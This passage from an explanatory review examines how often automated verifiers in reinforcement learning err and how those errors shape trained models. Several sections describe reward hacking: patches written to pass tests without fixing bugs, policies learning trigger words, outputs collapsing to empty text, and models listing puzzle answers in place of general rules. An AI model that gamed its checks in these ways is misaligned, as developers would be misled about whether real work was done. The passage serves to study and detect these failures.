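| One model trained with the original game | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the loss in accuracy. The comparison probably overstates the translator's advantage, because the model in the original game had no space to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee say this could also explain that model's low score. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation can also be a valid argument for the answer without being the reasoning the solver used.

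Current reasoning models don't seem to become more legible as they become more accurate. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the opening part of a reasoning trace and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models, traces from the more accurate ones tended to help less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helpfulness, although Kimi-K2-Thinking had both high accuracy and the most helpful traces.

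Roytburg and colleagues measured how much a correct trace helps a weaker model, not how easily a reader can find a mistake. The two seem related in mathematics and logic, where more helpful traces were somewhat easier for weak models to verify. The researchers also found that scores from open reward models didn't track helpfulness, so training against one of these models probably isn't enough to make reasoning legible.

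## How often are automated verifiers wrong, and in which direction?

Programmed answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject about 5% to 20% of correct answers in mathematics and around half in general science. Tests for code mostly make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong programs, although some also reject correct ones. Formal proof checkers are extremely reliable at determining whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. Models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, even when they are given the reference answer.

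These patterns all have exceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their review of verifier errors that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type.

### Answer checkers

An answer checker tests whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. A simple one strips out formatting such as extra spaces and compares the remaining characters, so it rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". A better checker also converts both strings to numbers and uses algebra software to compare answers that contain variables.

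Each addition to a checker covers more cases, but some always remain. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows one that rejects 45° when the reference is π/4, the same angle in radians. According to *TinyV* (2025), the main cause of such errors is ordinary words in the answer or the reference.

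Huang and colleagues measured how often automated checkers reject right answers. They collected a reasoning model's answers to four sets of mathematics problems and one set of general-science questions. GPT-4o labelled which answers matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with two people's (kappa 0.93). The table shows the share of right answers that three popular checkers rejected.

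| Questions | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Skywork-OR1 (hardest mathematics) | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| General science | 65% | 42% | 53% |

Verl's checker mostly compares characters, while the other two also interpret mathematical notation. At least 98% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. Because false positives are so rare, J is close to the share of correct answers accepted, which is about 0.95 for the better checkers on MATH but only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science. Checkers also rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models, which can solve harder questions whose answers are more difficult to compare.

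A checker with a low false-negative rate can still make many mistaken rejections. If 90% of a policy's outputs are correct and the checker rejects 5% of those along with all the incorrect ones, nearly a third of its rejections are wrong. This helps explain why 38.5% of 226,000 rejected outputs in *TinyV* were correct, as Gupta and Joshi report.

The checker's settings can matter as much as the mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection was a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. With the default settings, spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's mistakes.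 A checker that compares cleaned-up strings rejected 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals.

These figures aren't error rates for real outputs, because Xin did not measure how often models write answers in these forms. At least half of the rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation. Xin also describes the inputs as identical for all four checkers, but scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle. The results do show that two developers who both report using "Math-Verify" may be using quite different rewards.

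Answer checkers can also produce false positives. One of Xin's four checkers was right about every rewrite it could parse, but it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. It therefore rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, a pattern that an average would hide.

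Loose answer extraction can also make verifiers accept wrong outputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built a deliberately careless checker that takes the first number it finds, and it accepted 83% of a set of wrong outputs designed to test it. Requiring the policy to mark its final answer cut this to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers removed the rest. The study is small and artificial, but it also found a drawback to strictness in real software. A strict checker accepted no wrong outputs but could read only 76% of the test cases, while the more permissive Math-Verify could read 90%.

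### Tests for programs

A short set of tests checks a program on only a few inputs, so it tends to let wrong programs through. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that the public tests for programming problems caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs, a false-positive rate of 9% to 18%. Partial checks of logic puzzles caught only 35% to 56% of wrong solutions.

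Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but longer test suites also reject some correct ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, whose tests researchers have examined especially closely, contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. For each one, a model writes a change to the project's code, called a patch, which passes if the project's tests then pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers helped screen the tasks, with three people checking each one. It also gives an earlier Epoch AI estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks still contained errors.

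Later evidence suggests this figure was too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request.

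OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 chosen tasks is 82, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

Those flaws mostly cause false negatives. Rajan (2026) looked for false positives in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* by having a model write patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the problem. Rajan then compared the behavior of each patch that passed with that of the reference fix. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, the tests for 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%.

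A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, because a bug can have several valid fixes. If we count only patches that differed on a case the bug report mentions, the shares fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The 49 tasks also came from just two projects. Still, both runs used the same tests, so the increase shows that the number of errors a test suite lets through depends on how good the model is at finding them.

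Wrong patches are less common in samples that weren't chosen to find them. Rajan also checked 873 patches from a dataset used to train a coding model. All had been included because they passed their tests, and all differed from the reference fix. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong, and other ways of combining the model reviews gave 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts. These figures are shares of accepted patches, so they aren't directly comparable with the false-positive rates above, which are shares of wrong outputs.

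METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents from 2024 and 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. That figure allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Four developers reviewed 296 patches, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. But maintainers also care about code quality, and the agents had no chance to revise their work, so probably fewer than half of the test-passing patches were wrong.

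Better tests are hard to write. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the reference fix, replacing a false positive with a false negative. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. Engineers later repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. After those changes, Rajan still found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks accepted a wrong patch.

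### Formal proofs

In a proof checker such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every inference. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions, regardless of the proof's length or author.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person about 24 years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification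 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), along with a 76,000-line version posted five days after the first. A person could read the shorter version in five or six weeks, but the communities had certified the proof four days before that version appeared.

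People still have to check the statement. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence: every zero of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Someone must confirm that the Lean version, including its definitions, means the same thing. This is manageable for one conjecture, but much harder for a training set with thousands of problems, many of them translated into Lean by a model.

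In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for bad translations in five widely used sets of Lean problems. Automated checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of an error, such as a counterexample to the theorem. Many of the others are only warnings, and the totals count some problems more than once because the audit covered several versions of the same sets. FormalMath, the largest set, had 141 proven findings among 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its statements were proven faulty. The checks couldn't detect a well-formed statement whose meaning differs from the original's.

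Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. The rule that (a − b) + b = a is then false, since (2 − 3) + 3 gives 3. A translator who uses natural numbers when the problem needs integers can turn a true statement into a false one without getting an error message.

A bad translation can make a problem impossible or too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were unprovable as written. Two proof-writing models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another set, correcting statements that were weaker than intended lowered the models' scores. The most prominent example is Problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Harmonic's Aristotle system found a trivial proof of a version weaker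 than Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until then.

Models can help find such mismatches, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems selected for testing, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one command report success even when the kernel had not properly checked a proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

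Translation also limits how well Lean can check ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a model translates each answer into Lean and the system then tries to prove it. Of the answers this method accepts, 84.5% are right, making it less reliable than the rule-based checkers Huang and colleagues tested.

### Model judges with a reference answer

A model judge can mark 45° and π/4 as equivalent, so it is useful for answers that programmed rules can't handle, but it may also accept answers that don't match. Cai and colleagues measured the rates of false acceptance and false rejection on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives J, calculated from their rates as reported by Gupta and Joshi.

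| | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.90 |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50 |

The rule checker's J is similar to the estimates for expert graders of competition proofs, though the checker only compared final answers, which is easier than grading proofs. The model judge accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones more often than the rule checker did.

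Developers often combine the two methods by sending the model judge only the answers that the rules reject. If the judge in the table is as accurate on those answers as on the rest, the combination would reject 1.7% of right answers (10.4% × 16.2%). But it would accept 33.6% of wrong ones, because the rules reject every wrong answer and so send it to the judge. J would be 0.65, well below the 0.90 for the rules alone.

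The combination helps when the judge is better. Huang and colleagues supplemented the Hugging Face checker with a small model trained to verify answers. On Skywork-OR1, the share of right answers rejected fell from 12% to 2%, while the share of accepted answers that were right fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%. If two-thirds of the outputs were right, the false-positive rate would have risen from about 2% to 4%, and J from 0.86 to 0.94.

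Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that leans towards rejecting answers. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its J of 0.59 is close to that of the judge in the table, although the judge mostly errs in the other direction. The wrong answers in that test were artificial, however, and real ones may be harder to detect.

Average rates can also miss a serious weakness, because some model judges accept empty or formulaic text that contains no answer at all.

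Judges do much worse without a reference answer. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, a model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, though it was nearly always right when it rejected an answer. Gupta and Joshi describe another judge without a reference that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

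### Errors in the answer key

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong. People wrote or approved many of these references, so human error affects automated rewards too. Gupta and Joshi report mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, and in 62% of a sample of tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query. They also describe researchers who tried to build a set of deliberately wrong labels from answers that the answer key had marked wrong, but 16.4% of those answers were right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

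A wrong key can cause both kinds of error at once. In the earlier example of the car's average speed, the right answer is 40 km/h, but many people say 45. If the key listed 45, the checker would reject both right outputs and accept one of the two wrong ones, so J would be 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Random typos in a key are less harmful because a policy is unlikely to produce the same wrong number by chance.

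Formal problems can have the same defect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one whose original text swaps two variables in the general solution of an equation, so even a perfect translation into Lean would be false.

OpenAI found its flawed coding tasks by reviewing the ones a strong model kept failing. The same approach could help find errors in answer keys. If a strong policy repeatedly gives the same rejected answer to a question, a person should check the key before training continues.

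## What do verifier errors do to the model in training?

When a verifier's errors are random, training usually still works but takes longer, as long as the verifier accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous because training makes them more common, so a verifier that is almost always right before training can end up rewarding mostly wrong outputs. The training reward can rise in both cases, so developers need independent evidence of correctness to tell the two apart.

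### Why random errors scale the learning signal by J

Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong output with the same probability and rejects every right output with the same probability. Rad and colleagues worked out how GRPO responds to such a verifier. If a share w of the policy's outputs are wrong, the verifier accepts a share

q = (1 − w)(1 − false-negative rate) + w(false-positive rate)

Since J is 1 minus both error rates, this simplifies to

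q = (1 − false-negative rate) − Jw

Right outputs receive an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, which is Jw above the overall average. Wrong outputs receive an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, which is J(1 − w) below the overall average, so the two averages always differ by J. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), so in a large group the average advantage of right outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ.

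The table shows this lead for a policy that gets half of its outputs right.

| False positives | False negatives | J | σ | Lead of right outputs (J/σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

When J is 0.7, the training signal is about 70% as strong as with a perfect verifier. When J is zero, the signal disappears, and when J is negative, training makes wrong outputs more likely.

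In the simplest version of the model, w changes at a rate proportional to −(J/σ)w²(1 − w)², so it falls towards zero for any positive J and rises towards 100% for any negative J. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, training should take roughly twice as long as with a perfect verifier.

### Testing the prediction

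To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on its first attempt. The table shows results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs per setting.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
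| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted whether training raised or lowered accuracy, and even a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs was useful. But the runs were too short to show whether noisy verifiers eventually lead to the same accuracy as a perfect one, because those with noisier verifiers were still behind and still improving when training stopped.

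The two verifiers with J = 0.3 gave different results because σ depends on the type of error. For a policy that is right 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. With the groups of eight outputs used here, the values are closer, at roughly 0.75 and 0.60, because many groups contain no accepted output. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are often more damaging, but their formula implies that false negatives are more damaging when the policy is usually right. At 90% accuracy, J/σ would be 0.68 with only false negatives and 1.76 with only false positives. This may be why random false negatives were more damaging in an experiment on grade-school mathematics reported in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026).

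### Where random errors do more damage

"Rate, not fate" assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many developers use such a penalty, and Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. With a noisier verifier, the reward has less effect, so training settles with more wrong outputs, and further training doesn't remove them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with this kind of penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping raised scores by about 6 points in a short test.

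Some models are also more fragile than J predicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, one Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Qwen's tolerance disproportionately influences this field because 44 of the 46 training studies in their review used a Qwen model.

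How errors are grouped also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python exercises and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of outputs. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability r, the average advantage is 1 − 2r times its true value. This factor is again J, because both error rates equal r.

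With 20% of groups reversed, the policy's average test score was within a point of its score without noise, and with 30% reversed it was about two points lower. Later papers cite this work as evidence that training tolerates 15% noise, although the validation set had only 90 problems and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

At a noise rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 when whole groups were reversed, compared with 0.884 without noise. It was 0.863 when individual outputs were reversed and 0.852 when individual test results were. Plesner and colleagues point out that errors inside a group can scramble the ranking of its outputs, whereas reversing a whole group only inverts the order, and enough correct groups outweigh it. Some of these settings had only two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

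Real errors also tend to repeat. A wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time the question comes up, so more training doesn't average the error out. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

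### Can random rewards improve a model?

If J is zero, the policy should learn nothing. Yet Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The effect was mostly specific to that model and benchmark. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

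Researchers have proposed three explanations. The original one is that clipping favours outputs to which the policy already assigns high probability. This Qwen model often reasons by writing code, which works well for it, so random rewards could make this approach more common even though they contain no information about correctness.

A second group blames contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If so, random rewards might have made memorised answers easier to retrieve. On a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

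Other researchers argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that the gains depend on the model's strength, because they also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, so Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Contamination seems the best explanation for why the gains vanished on newer problems, but clipping could also have contributed to the gains.

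An experiment can also accidentally leave useful information in a supposedly random reward. Plesner and colleagues kept a penalty for outputs without a properly marked block of code, so their policy could still learn correct formatting at 50% noise. A gain on an old benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a verifier works. A developer should check whether random rewards produce the same gain on problems newer than the model.

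### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The J formula assumes that any wrong output could be a false positive. Suppose a verifier accepts every right output and the 1% of wrong ones that contain a particular phrase, so J = 0.99. On a hard question, the policy writes 16 wrong outputs, one of which contains the phrase. The verifier accepts that output, giving it an advantage of +3.87 and the others −0.26, so the update makes the phrase more likely. If the errors were random, a different output would benefit each time and the effects would mostly cancel.

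Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test of verifier errors on arithmetic problems. With a correct verifier, the policy solved 85.6% of the problems on the first attempt. When the verifier also accepted any output containing a certain trigger word, the policy learned to write the word and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The drop in accuracy depended on how often the policy produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it.

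Model judges have caused similar collapses without anyone planting a trigger. In one case from the same review, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock opening. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. Plesner and colleagues saw a milder decline with a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted whether programs would pass their tests. The judge's rewards kept rising while the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869. The researchers did only one run with each judge and didn't establish whether or how the policy exploited errors in the smaller one.

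A programmed check can have the same weakness if it tests only part of what the designer wants. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must find a general rule such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The original verifier checks only that the rule gives every train in the puzzle the correct label. A model can pass by listing the answers, for example "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound", without finding a general rule.

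The researchers' stricter check renames the trains and cars and applies the model's answer again, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each check. In the copy trained with the original check, the rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the original reward kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the copy trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero, so that model never developed the habit of listing names.

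Helff and colleagues also looked for this shortcut in finished models, using 1,000 puzzles.

| Model | Puzzles where it used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B and 7B | 0 |
| Eight models thought not to use RLVR | 0 |

Nearly all the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% of the hardest puzzles and used the shortcut on 74%. Some answers disguised the list as a rule.

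The researchers conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. Their training experiment shows that a weak check can cause it, but their survey is less conclusive, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models and two of the three Olmo models that definitely used RLVR never took the shortcut. Olmo 3.1 had more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3, which is consistent with the shortcut taking a long time to appear in some cases.

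### Why leaky tests did little harm

Repeatable false positives don't always lead to hacking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 of the MBPP Python exercises, using either the lenient original tests, about three per exercise, or a stricter set of about 105 per exercise. The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs of 400 steps for each test set. Zhang fixed the main comparisons in advance.

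Models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than those trained with the stricter tests. On held-out problems scored with the stricter kind of test, the models trained with stricter tests did only 0.20 points better (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The extra reward therefore came from the original tests' leniency, and training with them made the models neither better nor noticeably worse at programming.

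The policy was rewarded for wrong programs but didn't learn to write more of them. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed about the same throughout training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and on the exercise whose tests let through the most wrong programs, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. With no common trigger to learn, the policy had little to exploit. When right and wrong programs in a group both pass, they earn the same reward, so the update doesn't favour the wrong ones.

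Only about half of these supposed false positives were incorrect programs. The others failed mostly because of problems in the stricter tests, such as invalid inputs or rejections of correct code.

The experiment is reassuring only about small models and short training. Training with either set of tests raised accuracy on similar held-out exercises by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so bad tests had little improvement to prevent. Longer training might also reveal a shortcut, since the policy trained by Helff and colleagues showed no sign of its own for the first 250 steps. A stronger model might find a general way to pass weak tests.

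### Predicting which verifiers will be hacked

Some flawed verifiers are harmless and others aren't, so it would help to tell them apart before training. Arunkumar and colleagues studied this with a task in which a program can compute exactly how good an explanation is. In the task, access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool the agent is trying to use. The model being trained has to explain a decision by citing the features that led to it.

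There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can find every smallest set that guarantees a given decision. The exact reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (how fully the explanation covers one of these sets). The researchers made seven kinds of flawed reward and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each for 150 steps. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

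| Reward used in training | Pairs of explanations ranked wrongly | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One access rule missing | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Some related features treated as the same | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Model judge finds the cited features | 9% | 0.865 |
| 5% random noise | 4% | 0.821 |
| 15% random noise | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% random noise | 31% | 0.641 |
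| Only the decision checked | 50% | 0.714 |
| Recall without precision | 13% | 0.692 |
| Only sufficiency checked | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |

A sufficiency check tests whether the cited features guarantee the decision. Citing more features can never make an explanation less sufficient, so the policy padded its lists from five or six features to about eight. Its training reward approached the maximum while its true score fell. Rewarding recall without precision had the same effect.

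Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. The policy nearly always stated the decision correctly, so the outputs in a group usually earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. This check is the closest of the seven to an ordinary answer checker, and it did not improve the explanations.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these outcomes from how often a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, whether it scores explanations too high or too low on average, and how often a whole group earns the same reward. A verifier that scores too high may reward some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, while one that scores too low mostly wastes good examples. The sufficiency check did about as much damage as the heaviest noise, even though it ranked fewer pairs wrongly and gave no signal in about 40% of steps.

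The size of the damage was much harder to predict. In the original runs, the sufficiency check lowered the true score by 0.218 compared with the exact reward. In ten repetitions with different software, models and settings, it lowered the score every time, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Most of the other rewards, including the harmless model judge, had only one or two runs, so the judge's good result doesn't show that model judges are safe in general.

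### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

Most tasks have no exact score that would reveal accepted errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers can't, in general, find these errors by studying the training run either, even with a complete record of every prompt, output, reward and update.

Their argument compares two situations with the same verifier. In the first, every output the verifier accepts is right, while in the second, some accepted outputs are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so with the same random choices, the policy produces the same outputs and receives the same updates. The training records are therefore identical, and any alarm based on them that correctly goes off in the second situation also goes off falsely in the first.

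For the same reason, no fix is guaranteed to work. A verifier can accept the same outputs in two situations, even though the outputs that are right in one are wrong in the other. An update that removes errors in one situation then removes right answers in the other. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, and neither does a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

These proofs apply to methods whose only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts. A developer who understands the task can often rule out some of the possibilities. Helff and colleagues' renaming test does this using the fact that a general rule shouldn't depend on a train's name.

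Moya and colleagues also analysed when accepted errors spread. In a simple case with one correct output, one wrong output that the verifier accepts and one output that it rejects, whichever accepted output is more common becomes even more common relative to the other. In more realistic models, learning to produce correct outputs can also make similar-looking errors more likely. In one simulation, accuracy improved when 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start and fell when 50% were. At 30%, it improved at first and then fell.

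Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted outputs to find out whether they are correct. The method also pushes the model away from the errors the audits find, and adjusts this push so that it doesn't slow the overall rise in accepted outputs. They tested it on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two.

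With ordinary GRPO, the verifier ended up accepting 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs raised the share of correct ones to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. This was an easy case for audits, since nearly every error came from copying the hint and the audits were never wrong. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the audits cover all the policy's errors, although partial coverage was enough here.

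### What this means for people

A longer set of tests or a stronger model could supply the audit's labels, and Moya and colleagues don't require human ones. But the same argument applies to any automated auditor, because its own verdicts can't reveal which wrong outputs it has accepted. At some point, someone who knows what the task is for has to check whether accepted outputs serve that purpose, or at least whether the final check measures the right thing.

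Auditing a random sample of accepted outputs takes far less work than grading every output. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 50 minutes each, those audits would take 250 hours, compared with at least four million hours to grade every output from a run like R1-Zero's. The auditors need to be accurate, though. If they wrongly flagged 2% of correct outputs, a sample of 300 would contain about six false alarms and only about three real errors, so someone would have to review every flagged output again.

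Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. The count predicted which exercises would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). Developers could use a similar comparison to focus their audits on tasks where two checks disagree, but they would still need some random audits to find errors that both checks miss.

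One round of audits before training may not be enough, because a policy can discover new errors later. In the arithmetic experiment with planted triggers, Gupta and Joshi also tried replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. They report that doing this every ten steps was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay. To prevent a collapse, they had to do it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

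## Does rewarding right answers produce sound reasoning?

An answer checker gives a right answer the same reward whether the steps behind it are valid or not. Training on these rewards can still improve reasoning, because valid steps lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do. It seems to improve reasoning on hard mathematics, although many right answers still rest on flawed steps after training. On some simpler tasks, accuracy rises while the written reasoning becomes vague or stops affecting the answer.

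### Right answers without valid proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues had models write full solutions to 112 problems from 2025 competitions that ask only for a final answer, then had their expert judges check the reasoning in the solutions with the right answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were about equally good at finding answers, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The paper also gives a figure of 59.5% for o3's valid proofs, without making clear whether this is a share of all problems or only of those it answered correctly. Depending on the reading, 30% to 40% of o3's right answers came with flawed reasoning. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and in geometry.

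The judges graded finished solutions, so some of o3's gaps may have been in the write-up rather than in its reasoning. The comparison also can't show that answer rewards caused the difference, since nobody trained the same model with and without them.

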